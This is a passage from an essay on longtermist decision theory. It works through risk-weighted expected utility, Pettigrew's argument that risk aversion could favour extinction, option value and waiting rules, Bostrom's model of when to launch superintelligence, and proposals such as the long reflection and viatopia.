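Buchak's alternative, risk-weighted expected utility, starts from the worst outcome a plan could have and adds each possible improvement on it. She weights each improvement by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well and r is a function that represents the person's attitude to risk. If a plan has three possible outcomes with utilities u₁, u₂ and u₃, from worst to best, its value is:

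u₁ + r(p₂)·(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃)·(u₃ − u₂)

Here p₂ is the probability of getting at least u₂, and p₃ is the probability of getting u₃. The function r rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an improvement with a 50% chance counts for a quarter of its size instead of half, so worse outcomes have more influence.

Up to now extinction has been the worst outcome, with a score of 0. But a long future full of suffering could be worse than extinction, so the scale has to run below zero. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, use a gamble with a 70% chance of utopia, worth +100, and a 30% chance of dystopia, worth −100. Its expected value is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = +40. With r(p) = p², its risk-weighted value is:

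−100 + 0.7² × 200 = −100 + 98 = −2

A planner with this attitude to risk would therefore prefer certain extinction, at 0, to a future with an expected value of +40.

Suppose somebody reduces the chance of dystopia from 30% to 25%, which raises the chance of utopia to 75%. The risk-weighted value becomes −100 + 0.75² × 200 = +12.5, so the planner now wants humanity to survive. But her risk aversion would still lead her to trade this future, whose expected value has risen to 50, for a guaranteed bland one worth 13.

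### Pettigrew's model

In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) applies Buchak's theory to the whole future of humanity. His model has four possible futures. He measures their value in utiles, where one utile is the value of a year of human life lived with constant, extraordinary pleasure.

| Future | What happens | Value in utiles | Probability if nobody intervenes |
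|---|---|---|---|
| Long happy | Ten billion people at a time live wonderful lives for a billion years | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Mediocre | Humanity lasts as long at a mediocre level, or has a shorter and happier future | 10^11 | About 99% |
| Extinction | Humanity dies out within a century | 10^4 | 1 in 100 |
| Long miserable | Ten billion people at a time suffer for a billion years, perhaps as slaves of a small oligarchy | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million |

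A donor can do nothing, give to a Happy Future Fund that makes extinction less likely, or give to a Quiet End Foundation that makes painless extinction more likely. Both charities change the chance of extinction by the same amount, and the probabilities of the other three outcomes rise or fall in proportion.

Pettigrew gives that amount in words as one in ten thousand, but the fraction he prints beside it is 1/10^5, or one in 100,000. He must have intended the fraction, because he says a gift to the Happy Future Fund raises expected value by about a billion utiles. A change of one in 100,000 produces that increase, while a change of one in ten thousand would produce ten billion.

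By expected value, the Happy Future Fund is easily the best choice. Saving a hundred young children from a fatal illness would add only about 7,000 years of life by comparison. Pettigrew then sets r(p) = p^k, where a higher k means more aversion to risk. He finds that when k is above 1.5, the ranking reverses, with the Quiet End Foundation best and the Happy Future Fund worst. That level of risk aversion is not extreme, since at k = 1.5 a 50% chance of seeing 100 new species of bird is worth about the same as seeing 35 for certain.

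The reversal happens because Buchak's rule gives a very unlikely best outcome less weight than its probability and a very unlikely worst outcome more. When k is 1.5, the long happy future has a probability of 10^−5 but a weight of only about 3 × 10^−8, while the long miserable future has a probability of 10^−7 and a weight of about 1.5 × 10^−7. The miserable future therefore gets almost five times as much weight as the happy one, despite being a hundred times less likely. According to the formula, the ranking already reverses at a k of about 1.41, slightly below Pettigrew's figure.

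His result holds for k of 1.5 or more, whatever the initial chance of extinction, and for much larger or smaller changes in that chance. Counting animals or digital minds doesn't strengthen the case for the Happy Future Fund, because they could suffer in the miserable future as well as flourish in the happy one. Art and science might make the happy future better without making the miserable one worse, but at k = 1.6 the rule still ranks the Quiet End Foundation higher even if they multiply the value of the happy future by eight.

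The result is less secure if both charities also improve the futures in which humanity survives. At k = 1.5, the Happy Future Fund quickly becomes the better option again. At k = 2, it can still be the worse option even when the charities' work makes the happy future 18 times more likely relative to the miserable one.

The result also depends on two other numbers. At k = 1.5, the Happy Future Fund is again the best choice if the chance of the miserable future is below about one in 24 million instead of one in ten million, and nobody can estimate such a probability that precisely. The same is true if the mediocre future is worth about seven times what Pettigrew assumes. His figure makes a mediocre year of life worth a hundred-millionth of a wonderful one. If a mediocre year were worth even a thousandth of a wonderful one, the mediocre future would be worth 10^16 utiles, and no reasonable amount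 of risk aversion would favour extinction. Extinction therefore looks attractive in the model partly because Pettigrew assumes that a mediocre future is worth almost nothing. Someone who thinks a peaceful but unambitious civilisation is a fairly good outcome has much less reason to accept the conclusion.

### Does morality require aversion to risk?

Pettigrew's weaker argument applies only to people who are already risk-averse. He suggests that morality determines what they should value, but that they may use their own attitude to risk when deciding how to pursue it. His stronger argument is that everyone should be cautious on behalf of the people their choices affect.

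Pettigrew imagines a climber leading a group of eight on a single rope. If she goes on and falls, everyone will be badly hurt. The members agree about the chances and how much the summit is worth, but three would turn back and five would continue. She has no time to consult them. He thinks she should turn back, because people who choose for others should give extra weight to the more risk-averse among them.

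Buchak proposed a stricter rule. When we choose for one person and don't know their attitude to risk, we should assume the most risk-averse attitude that is reasonable. She suggested that the limit is close to caring five times as much about the worse half of the possibilities as about the better half, or a k of about 2.6. Pettigrew thinks her rule leaves out too much evidence. For example, a government may build nuclear power stations even if a few reasonable people think the danger outweighs the benefit. He would average the attitudes of everyone affected, giving more weight to cautious people, but only where the choice could harm them. Since most people are risk-averse and future people probably will be too, the average could easily be cautious enough to favour the Quiet End Foundation.

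He does not claim to know what to conclude from this. He hopes the argument will make people think harder about risk, but he does not want it to change where they give their money.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh question whether other people's attitudes to risk should matter at all. If Bob's caution is only his judgement about how to pursue his goals, someone acting in his interests has little reason to copy it, unless she is his legal proxy or elected representative. If his caution does reflect his interests, respecting it may conflict with impartiality. They construct two policies for a pair of people with Allais's preferences. The policies have identical chances of producing identical patterns of benefits and differ only in who gets which. An impartial policymaker should apparently find them equally good, even though both people prefer the same one.

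They also explain the climbing case without giving special weight to the risk-averse, by holding that the leader should not expose people to serious harm without their consent. This explanation fits other cases better. For example, a surgeon may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even if she doesn't know how he feels about risk in general.

Future people raise a further problem, because our choices affect who will exist and what they will be like. Suppose that a woman could have a child in her turbulent twenties, who would be either very happy or very unhappy and would grow up risk-averse. If she waited until her stable thirties, she would have a different child, who would certainly be fairly satisfied and would grow up to love risk. Whichever child she has, that child's attitude to risk implies that she should have made the other choice. Similarly,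 a civilisation that spent a thousand years in safety might produce people who prize safety, so their approval would be poor evidence that their ancestors chose well.

Mogensen (*Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, 2022) accepts for the sake of argument that we should respect other people's attitudes to risk, and asks how to do this for a group. Suppose Afryea and Beom-seok each have 5 units of welfare, and a coin-flip would give one of them 11 units and the other none. Both weight a probability p by r(p) = p², so each values the coin-flip at 0.5² × 11 = 2.75 and would rather keep the 5. But total welfare is 10 without the coin-flip and 11 with it, however the coin lands. Pettigrew's method combines everyone's risk attitudes into one and applies it to total welfare, so it favours the coin-flip that they both reject.

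Pettigrew replies that anyone who wants to maximise total welfare must sometimes overrule a unanimous preference. Mogensen agrees, but points out that someone who does this can hardly claim to be acting out of respect for the preferences she overrules. Adding up each person's own risk-weighted welfare would respect them better, but a total utilitarian cannot do that, since it sometimes means choosing an outcome that is certain to be worse in total.

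It is also hard to apply to people who may never exist. Mogensen thinks a person who exists in only some possible futures has no level of welfare in the others, so nobody can calculate her risk-weighted welfare across all of them. He tries evaluating each possible population separately and then combining the results. In his example, adding someone with a life worth living to one of three possible outcomes lowers a plan's score from 6.67 to about 4.6, which looks absurd. He knows of no method that avoids both problems.

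These replies seriously weaken the claim that morality requires everyone to be risk-averse about the long-run future. They don't affect Pettigrew's weaker argument, because a planner may still be risk-averse herself.

### Modest futures, extinction or fewer terrible futures

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh have a more practical answer for such a planner. She could work directly against whatever might make a long future miserable, such as permanent totalitarianism, war or factory farming, instead of hastening extinction. If both approaches reduce the probability of a miserable future by the same amount, the first is better whatever her attitude to risk, because it makes good or middling futures more likely rather than extinction. Attempts to hasten extinction might also fail, since people would not all stop having children voluntarily, and violent methods, such as engineering a great-power war, could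 leave survivors in a worse world.

The table uses Pettigrew's numbers to show how much difference the extra options make. It gives the value of four plans in trillions of utiles. One plan shifts all of the long miserable future's tiny probability to the mediocre future, and another guarantees the mediocre future.

| Plan | Expected value | Risk-weighted, k = 1.5 | Risk-weighted, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
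| Do nothing | 99.1 | −1.09 | −1.90 |
| Remove the long miserable future only | 100.1 | 0.41 | 0.099 |
| Guarantee the mediocre future | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.100 |
| Certain extinction within a century | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 |

Both risk-averse planners prefer certain extinction to doing nothing, but neither would choose it if she could remove the miserable future or guarantee the mediocre one. The planner with k = 1.5 would remove the miserable future and leave the happy one possible. The planner with k = 2 would guarantee the mediocre future, by a margin of about 1%, and give up 99.9% of the expected value. The preference switches at a k of about 1.94, because guaranteeing the mediocre future also removes the 1% chance of extinction. If a plan removed both extinction and misery and kept the chance of the happy future, a planner with any k would prefer it to guaranteed mediocrity.

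A planner who follows Buchak's rule never turns down a chance of something better if it doesn't make anything worse more likely. She settles for a modest future only when pursuing the best futures adds some danger. A planner who penalises variance may turn down such a chance even when it adds no danger. Suppose one plan guarantees a future worth 50, and another gives a 90% chance of that same future and a 10% chance of one worth 100. With the risk function r(p) = p², the second plan is worth 50.5, so Buchak's planner takes it. A planner who subtracts a tenth of the variance from the expected value scores it at 55 − 22.5 = 32.5 and chooses the guaranteed 50.

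If no future is worse than extinction, risk aversion can't favour extinction, but it does justify giving up more of the future's value for a better chance of survival. When survival is already likely, a planner with r(p) = p^k will give up roughly k% of the value of surviving futures for one more percentage point of survival. The world government described earlier removed a 1% risk of extinction but made the future 5% worse. The planner would accept this trade only if k were above about 5.1, roughly twice the most that Buchak considers reasonable. Moderate risk aversion therefore doesn't justify large losses of quality for small gains in safety.

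Risk aversion can also conflict with keeping options open. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine two planets that have a 70% chance of both becoming utopias and a 30% chance of both becoming dystopias. A planner with r(p) = p² thinks this gamble is not worth taking on either planet, so she intends to end civilisation on ours. She can do so now, or wait to see whether humanity develops the means to prevent civilisation on the other planet too, which has a 50% chance of happening. Suppose utopia is worth 100, no civilisation 0 and dystopia −100. Ending ours now leaves only the gamble on the other planet, which is worth −2. Waiting gives a 15% chance of dystopia there, a 50% chance of no civilisation and a 35% chance of utopia, which is worth −15.5. She would therefore rather act now than gain an option that she would want to use. This is because the added chance of no civilisation cuts the weight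 on utopia to a quarter of what it was but only roughly halves the weight on dystopia. Risk aversion of this kind gives a planner reason to avoid the waiting that most cautious long-run strategies recommend.

As k rises, improvements on the worst outcome count for less. The limiting case is maximin, which ignores probabilities and chooses the plan whose worst possible outcome is best. On Pettigrew's numbers, a planner who followed maximin would rank guaranteed mediocrity first. She would also be indifferent between certain extinction and removing only the miserable future, because extinction is the worst outcome of both, even though the second plan has a 99% chance of survival. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran generalises Buchak's theory so that it can include maximin and still favour a plan that has at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching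 some. A planner who used his version could break the tie in favour of removing only the miserable future.

But no realistic plan could guarantee a mediocre future or completely rule out a miserable one. If the miserable future is worse than extinction, every plan that lets humanity survive has the same worst outcome, however unlikely, so a strict follower of maximin would choose extinction if she could make it certain.

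## When keeping options open becomes never choosing

A planner can have good reason to wait even if she doesn't mind risk. Suppose a civilisation could send out settlers it could never call back. The settlement is equally likely to be worth +100 or −60, so sending the settlers now has an expected value of 20. If the civilisation waits until it knows the settlement's value, it sends the settlers only in the good case. It then gets 100 half the time and nothing the other half, for an expected value of 50. The additional 30 is the option value of waiting.

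Delay usually destroys some of the value too. If it destroys a fraction d, waiting is worth 50 × (1 − d), which is more than 20 as long as d is below 60%. A civilisation that expects to learn the answer should therefore accept even a delay that destroys half the value rather than choose before it knows.

### Irreversible choices

Economists first worked out the value of keeping options open by studying whether to develop wilderness. In 1974, Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the economist Claude Henry showed that irreversible development deserves a stricter test than an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits. A government that leaves a valley alone can still dam it next year, but it can't undo the damming. If people may later learn more about what the valley is worth, leaving it alone has an extra value that the ordinary comparison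 misses. This is true even if the government is indifferent to risk.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, explains in its account of cost–benefit analysis that waiting has this extra value only when the outcome is uncertain, the decision can't be reversed and there is a chance to learn more. If nobody will learn anything about the settlement, people who wait lose time and face the same gamble later. If they can recall the settlers, they may as well send them and see what happens.

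According to the same account, the costs of a policy can also be irreversible. A fishing fleet, for example, is of little use for anything except fishing. Similarly, a civilisation that builds a permanent surveillance system so that it can wait safely may be unable to dismantle it. Waiting can therefore close some options while keeping others open.

Economists also use "option value" in two senses. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck popularised a version for firms in a 1994 book on investment. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, examined how it relates to the idea he had developed with Arrow, and Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, gives the exact relation. Arrow and Fisher's version, now called quasi-option value, is the value of learning for someone who has already decided to wait. Dixit and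 Pindyck's is the net value of waiting, given that one will learn.

If delay reduces the settlement's value by 70%, waiting is worth 15 to people who will learn the answer and 6 to people who won't. The quasi-option value is the difference, 9. But settling now is worth 20, so the net value of waiting is −5, and waiting is a mistake even though it has option value.

### How uncertainty can favour ambition

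Option value grows with uncertainty. If the settlement were worth either +140 or −100, settling now would still have an expected value of 20, but waiting to learn would be worth 70 instead of 50. A wider spread benefits people who can refuse the bad outcome, because only the size of the gain affects them.

Being able to wait and learn can make a patient civilisation bolder. Consider a project worth either +1,000 or −1,100, with equal chances. Its expected value is −50, so a planner who must decide today rejects it permanently. A planner who can first find out which outcome it would have goes ahead only if the outcome is good, so the opportunity is worth 500 to her. Many of a civilisation's most ambitious projects may be like this, too dangerous to attempt now but worth attempting once people understand them.

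People can also learn by acting on a small scale. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some of his conclusions about option value had to be modified when developers could choose how much to develop, instead of all or nothing. Suppose a trial settlement a tenth of the full size quickly reveals the truth. In the good case, people build the rest and get the full 100. In the bad case, they lose 6 and stop. The trial is worth 47 on average, which is better than waiting idly unless waiting also reveals the truth and loses less than 6% of the value.

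Where small trials are possible, people can act while keeping their options open. But such trials may not be possible for the choices that matter most. Even a few settlers around one star could found a hostile civilisation that spreads by itself, and a short trial of a world government wouldn't show how a permanent one would behave after a thousand years.

### A waiting rule with no natural end

In the settlement example, the wait ends when people learn the answer, but Dixit and Pindyck's model of investment has no such moment. A firm can pay a fixed cost once, at any time, for a project whose value rises and falls at random. It can't get the money back, so it has to decide how high the value must be before it invests.

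Let V be the project's current value, σ the size of its random movements over a year, and ρ the discount rate, which measures how fast benefits lose value by coming later. Assume that V has no trend. While the firm waits, it holds an option to invest, and this option has to grow in value at the rate ρ, on average, to be worth holding. That condition makes the option's value proportional to V raised to a power β, where ½σ²β(β − 1) = ρ. Solving for β gives:

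β = ½ + √(¼ + 2ρ/σ²)

The firm should invest once the project's value, V, reaches β/(β − 1) times its cost. If σ is 0.2, meaning V typically moves by about 20% in a year, and the discount rate is 4%, then β is 2 and the firm should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. If the discount rate is 0.01%, β falls to about 1.005 and the threshold rises to about 202 times the cost. A very patient investor loses almost nothing by waiting another year, so she turns down even projects worth many times their cost.

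The investor with the 0.01% discount rate may well never invest. When V has no trend, the chance that it ever rises to a given multiple of its present level is one divided by that multiple. If a project is worth exactly its cost today, the firm with the 4% rate has a 50% chance of ever investing in it, while she has a 1 in 202 chance. Even if the project is already worth 100 times its cost, she is slightly more likely than not to never start it.

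She gains very little from this patience. If she starts the project today, when it is worth 100 times its cost, her profit is 99 times the cost. If she follows the rule, her expected profit is about 99.16 times the cost, which is less than 0.2 per cent higher. To get that increase, she gives up a certain profit of 99 times the cost for roughly even chances of 201 times the cost later or nothing (assuming that the project's value is fixed once it starts). A risk-averse planner would refuse that exchange and start at once. This investor waits because she is patient, and waiting makes her outcome much more uncertain.

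Whether the model applies to a civilisation depends mainly on its assumption that the uncertainty never resolves. V keeps moving however long anyone studies it, and its past movements give no clue to future ones. Prices may behave roughly like this for a long time, but people may be able to find out whether a certain kind of digital mind is conscious, or whether distant settlers would stay peaceful. The model also assumes that the opportunity never expires and that no rival takes it first.

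When people can research the answer, waiting is worthwhile only for a limited time. Suppose a century of research has a probability p of revealing whether the settlement is worth +100 or −60, and each century of delay reduces the value by 1%. Waiting one more century before deciding is then worth 0.99 × (20 + 30p), which exceeds the expected value of settling now, 20, only when p is above about 0.67%. If p starts at 30% and halves every century, because researchers answer the easiest questions first, people should wait for at most six centuries. After that, they should send the settlers even if they still don't know.

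They have to judge p correctly, though. Suppose they always believe that the next century has a 5% chance of settling the matter, when the true chance is 0.1%. They will wait a thousand centuries on average, and the settlement will be worth about 4.5 to them instead of the 20 they could have had at the start, even though each decision to wait looks right by their own estimate. This seems a more likely way for a civilisation to end up never choosing than the random movements in Dixit and Pindyck's model, because people can keep hoping for an answer long after research has stopped producing any.

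### What a year of delay costs

The loss from delay looks enormous as a number of lives but negligible as a share of the total. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom estimated that each second of delay loses at least ten trillion potential lives, or about 10^29 if computers can run human minds. He thought this should matter to many people besides utilitarians, including those who value friendship, noble character or beauty, provided that they don't count a life for less because others exist or because it comes later.

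As a share, though, a second's delay loses only about one part in 3 × 10^16 of an opportunity that lasts a billion years. A planner compares this loss with the share she expects to gain by waiting, so the total number of lives cancels out.

In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) makes a similar calculation for galaxies. Because space is expanding ever faster, distant galaxies keep passing beyond the reach of anything that leaves Earth, even at the speed of light. About 20 billion galaxies are still reachable, and about three become unreachable every year. The reachable volume shrinks by about one part in five billion a year, so a delay of a million years would lose about 0.02% of the galaxies, 100 million years about 2%, and a billion years about 20%. After roughly 150 billion years, people could reach only the 55 galaxies in our own group.

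Ord concludes that there is little reason to rush. A year's delay is worthwhile if it improves the speed of spacecraft, the chance of success or the quality of what people eventually build by one part in five billion. He had already considered and rejected a strategy of haste in *The Precipice*. His figures depend on the standard theory that the expansion of space will keep accelerating, and he warns that a different theory would need a new analysis.

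On this measure, people who consider the settlement worth +100 or −60 could wait more than a billion years for an answer before they lost 60% of the galaxies. But a declining chance of learning anything can end the wait far sooner. If p again starts at 30% and halves every century, and each century of delay loses only one part in 50 million of the galaxies, people should give up after 25 centuries, which is a long wait by historical standards but a very short one by Ord's.

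A civilisation that puts off a choice may also face unrelated dangers while it waits. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, compares the risk of launching an advanced AI system with the risk that something else destroys civilisation in the meantime. In Binder's model, people should launch when another year of safety work would raise the chance of a successful launch by a smaller proportion than the year's risk from other causes. If that other risk is 0.1% a year, they should launch once a year's work would raise the chance of success by less than 0.1% of its current value.

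Existential security therefore weakens the case for ever acting. If the yearly risk from other causes falls to one in a million, people should keep waiting for improvements a thousand times smaller. The table applies Dixit and Pindyck's rule to different yearly losses from waiting, treating each loss as the discount rate and keeping σ, the volatility of a project's value, at 0.2. Nobody has estimated σ for a civilisation's projects, so only the table's pattern is informative.

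| Source of the cost | Yearly cost of waiting | Value at which to act |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary investor's discount rate | 4% | 2 times cost |
| Deaths of people now alive, if they have 40 years left on average | 2.5% | 2.4 times cost |
| Existential risk of about 1% per century | 0.01% | 202 times cost |
| Loss of reachable galaxies | 0.00000002% | About 100 million times cost |

### The cost to people now alive

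The figure of 40 years comes from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, in which Bostrom (2026) returns to the question of delay. He asks when people who already exist should want someone to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. His first calculation compares launching now with never launching. Without superintelligence, people have about 40 years left on average. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching now gives people more expected years of life if (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x must be below about 97%. If successful AI would raise remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit is 33%.

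People could also launch later, once researchers have made the system safer. Let p₀ be the chance that a launch today would kill everyone and r the rate at which safety work reduces that chance. Let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, which are 1/40 and 1/1,400. The wait that maximises expected years of life is:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

When the expression inside the brackets is 1 or less, people should launch immediately. If the initial risk is 50% and safety work cuts it by 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years. If the work cuts it by 50% a year, the best wait is 3.9 years, because the risk soon becomes small. If the work cuts it by only 1% a year, people should launch immediately, because their chance of dying while they waited would outweigh the gain in safety.

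These waits are short and leave a lot of danger. In the case with a 9.4-year wait, the launch still has about a 19% chance of killing everyone. The calculation in *Astronomical Waste* implies that removing that 19% would justify a delay of more than 180 million years. The two results are so far apart because people now alive lose about 2.5% of what they hope for in a year of waiting. That is over 100 million times the share of the reachable universe that humanity loses in the same year.

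A higher discount rate, which means caring less about the future, shortens the wait in Dixit and Pindyck's model but lengthens it in Bostrom's, where a rate of 3% a year extends the wait from 9.4 years to 11.3. Discounting shrinks the benefit of a successful launch, which is mostly life in distant centuries, more than it shrinks the danger, which is to the next few decades. The effect reverses if life after the launch would be much better as well as longer, because impatient people then want the improvement soon.

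*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* sets aside future generations, and Bostrom accepts that a complete answer would need factors he left out. In a note to the online version, he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. Most people care whether humanity has a future after they die, and anyone who gives that future much weight should accept far less risk than 19%. But a planner who gives some weight to existing people can't treat a wait of millions of years as nearly harmless, as they could if only the loss of galaxies mattered.

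Better medicine would give a civilisation one less reason to hurry. Bostrom thinks that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years even without superintelligence, it might be best to wait 50 years before launching it, since most of them could expect to still be alive.

### Pauses that harden

Bostrom's slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He favours moving quickly until the technology exists and then pausing briefly, because researchers learn most when they can study the real system. In one version of his model, researchers test the system each time they cut the risk by another fifth, and it fails with a probability equal to the remaining risk. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and late if it keeps failing. A civilisation could treat other irreversible steps the same way, by deciding beforehand what evidence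 would be enough to go ahead. Bostrom adds that this helps only if the people in charge base their decision on the results.

People who postpone a choice to keep their options open may never make it. A pause could begin as a brief moratorium and become a permanent ban, or governments could extend it again and again without ever making it permanent. People often care far more about an immediate cost than about the same cost a little later. Someone who has resolved to swim may stand for minutes at the edge of cold water. A steady discount rate could explain her hesitation only if she discounted the future at about 50% a minute. A government might similarly plan to launch in ten years, decide when the day comes that it is not ready, and choose a new date.

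A society can put off choosing forever even if everyone is perfectly consistent. Suppose the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, so each would gain by waiting a few more decades. By then, others with the same reasons to wait will have replaced them. The old and the sick would prefer to go ahead, but they are never in charge.

Competition would probably end the repeated delays. A company that pauses while it is ahead has to resume when a rival catches up. Bostrom is more worried about a single dominant power, or an international body with wide discretion over timing, because nobody else could then go ahead. Cautious strategies tend to recommend this kind of coordination, since a pause that rivals ignore gives little safety. MacAskill and Assadi favour treaties that lapse unless governments renew them, so that inaction would end the pause instead of prolonging it. But people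 who keep postponing a launch might also keep renewing the treaty.

### Who will do the choosing

So far we have assumed that later people always choose correctly once they know the facts. An option is worth much less if they might misuse it. Suppose that the people who finally decide about the settlement choose correctly with probability c, whether it is a good idea or a bad one. Ignoring losses from delay, waiting is then worth 80c − 30. It beats settling now only if c is above 62.5%, and if c is below 37.5%, even ruling out the settlement for ever would be better than waiting.

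A more specific criticism of option value is that it fails when people need it most. Critics usually have in mind the argument that humanity should avoid extinction even if a long future might be terrible, because later generations can always end or reform a civilisation that turns out badly. But a terrible future would probably be terrible partly because of who runs it. A regime that keeps slaves, for example, could free them but doesn't want to.

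Suppose 90% of surviving futures are worth +50 and 10% are worth −100, so the average is 35. If people could bring every terrible future up to 0, the average would be 45, so the option to do this is worth 10. Now suppose decent people are in charge of all the good futures but only one in ten of the terrible ones. They run 91% of all surviving futures, but the option is worth only 1, because nearly all the futures they run are already good.

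How much this matters depends on why bad futures are bad. If a civilisation created billions of digital minds without realising that they suffer, and was horrified to find out, it would immediately use its option to change course. The argument applies much more strongly to futures that come from cruelty, indifference or a struggle for power, and nobody knows what proportion of bad futures those would be.

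Distrust of later people alone doesn't justify acting now either, because today's people may be worse judges. Waiting can also improve judgement, which is the aim of proposals such as the long reflection. If a wait raised c from 70% to 90%, the choice about the settlement would be worth 42 instead of 26. That gain could justify a long delay.

Waiting might also leave people well informed and decent but unwilling to try anything bold. They would refuse the settlement whether or not it was a good idea. The option their ancestors preserved by waiting would then be worth nothing, while settling at once would have had an expected value of 20.

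## Whether a society could wait without stagnating

Whether people lose the will to act during a long wait probably depends on what they are allowed to do in the meantime and how the wait ends. Philosophers have proposed two main designs for such a period, the long reflection and viatopia. Critics think the long reflection could turn into a permanent state that nobody chose.

### The long reflection

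Ord's plan puts the long reflection between reaching existential security and achieving humanity's potential. Reaching security means escaping the immediate dangers and building safeguards so that such dangers are never a serious threat again. Ord, as quoted in *What is existential security*, says these safeguards will involve major changes to norms and institutions. Many of the norms and institutions needed for a long wait would therefore exist before the reflection began.

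Ord's suggested length for the long reflection, centuries or more, is the shortest listed in the EA Forum's entry. A 2019 research agenda for the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford mentions perhaps tens of thousands of years, the writer Wei Dai thousands or millions, and MacAskill perhaps a million. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects two 2018 interviews in which MacAskill described the idea. In one, he imagined ten billion people spending 10,000 years debating what is valuable, and compared this to someone thinking about her values for a few minutes before choosing a career. If humanity lasts another billion years, 10,000 years is the same share of its future as seven hours of an 80-year life.

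In MacAskill's version, people could become more intelligent and more empathetic, learn more science and end poverty. AI systems could offer them arguments and new moral experiences, while people kept the final judgement or handed it over very gradually. People would not tell AI systems to work out what is right and then do it, which he thought would be reckless. They also would not settle other stars or build civilisation in one particular way.

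Ord's version is looser. He told Fitch that many people would have other projects, and that the reflection would be a public conversation anyone could join. Participants might discuss whether all humans should keep certain qualities, or whether civilisations on different planets would need a constitution to stop them from attacking one another. He gave a more exact rule in a comment on Wei Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026). People would delay only radical technologies and choices, such as superintelligent AI or spreading across the galaxy. They could take such a step once they were sure that its risk was low or unavoidable and had judged it worthwhile. Ideally, he would give the process thousands of years, and at most millions.

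### Viatopia

MacAskill's newer proposal starts from the philosopher John Rawls's idea of primary goods, things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. In the January 2026 essay for Forethought, he suggests that societies have primary goods too. His examples are material abundance, scientific knowledge and technology, very low catastrophic risk, the ability to gain from trade, and enough coordination to avoid war and other destructive competition.

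He adds conditions that would help a society steer. It should keep a wide variety of futures possible, and its people should be able and willing to reflect on their values. Better arguments should win out over time in its collective debates, and its decision-making should help people achieve what they value as fully as possible. It should also be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements.

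MacAskill contrasts aiming for viatopia with two other approaches. Utopians decide what the ideal society is and aim for it, and he thinks their record is bad because each generation's ideal has looked obviously wrong to its descendants. Karl Popper's "piecemeal engineering", which the futurist Kevin Kelly later called protopianism, means solving the most urgent problems one at a time without an overall goal. MacAskill sees a lot in its favour, but he expects the arrival of superintelligent AI to raise many huge problems at once, and people will need some way to rank them. For example, they will have to decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom and security. Even without agreeing on an ideal society, they could ask which choice moves them closer to viatopia.

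A viatopia has no set length and no list of forbidden projects. Abundance and technology are among its goods, so people would not have to halt growth to build one. The danger comes from the stability condition, because arrangements that nobody can easily overturn might outlast their purpose, and MacAskill's list includes no procedure for leaving a viatopia.

### How a pause could become permanent

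Critics of the long reflection describe three steps by which it might become rigid. First, stopping irreversible change requires very strong control. Many irreversible changes come from small choices that push in the same direction, rather than from one big decision. Millions of people buy cars, for example, and within a few decades whole cities depend on them and could be rebuilt only at enormous cost. To prevent nuclear war, a government would have to watch a limited number of weapons and factories, but to prevent every change of this kind for centuries, it would have to watch nearly everyone.

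The preparations may also settle questions that people meant to leave open. Stocker argues in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2020) that removing the risk of nuclear war might take a world government, or a single power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. But whether to have either is the kind of question the reflection should answer. The same is true of human enhancement, which MacAskill thought might come before the reflection.

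Stocker also expects people to break the pause. A group might gain so much by reaching the galaxy first that it would rather leave early than wait, and every group would know that the others were thinking the same way. He concludes that everybody would see no chance of completing the reflection unless authoritarian institutions enforced it.

That conclusion is too strong. Suppose that a completed reflection is worth twice as much to a group as leaving first, and that leaving after another group is worth nothing. The group should then wait as long as it thinks the chance of anybody else leaving early is below one half. For that to hold, the annual chance of a breach must be below about one in 430 for a 300-year pause, and below about one in 14,000 for a 10,000-year pause. Short pauses might therefore survive on mutual trust, but the longer ones that MacAskill described would probably need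 enforcement. They would also require some 500 generations to give up gains for people further from them in time than we are from the builders of the pyramids.

In the second step, people come to value the static order. Those who grew up with it would know no other way of life, and many might see constant discussion and little change as proper, even ideal. Stocker compares them to Aristotle, who defended slavery in a society that depended on it. The reflection's philosophers might defend their own society just as blindly. They might also enjoy their work, and Stocker asks why anyone who could spend 10,000 years on a shared philosophical project would ever want to stop.

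In the third step, a minority that likes the pause keeps everyone else in it, which it can do if ending the pause requires a very broad consensus. Suppose there are 20 groups that decide independently, though real groups rarely do, and each is 90% likely to support a good proposal for ending the pause. If every group has a veto, the proposal passes only about 12% of the time. If two-thirds of the groups are enough, it passes 99.8% of the time, while a bad proposal that each group is only 30% likely to support passes about 0.03% of the time. Giving every group a veto therefore adds little protection against ending the pause rashly and makes it much harder to end the pause when that is justified.

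A world government could make all three steps more likely. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who says a global totalitarian state could stagnate economically and scientifically "without falling behind", because it would have no rivals. Its leaders might even prefer stagnation, since it is easier to ban all change than to ban only the changes that threaten them. Assadi also mentions the economist Robin Hanson's idea that legal systems, software and firms decay with age, and that without competition a world government might decay too.

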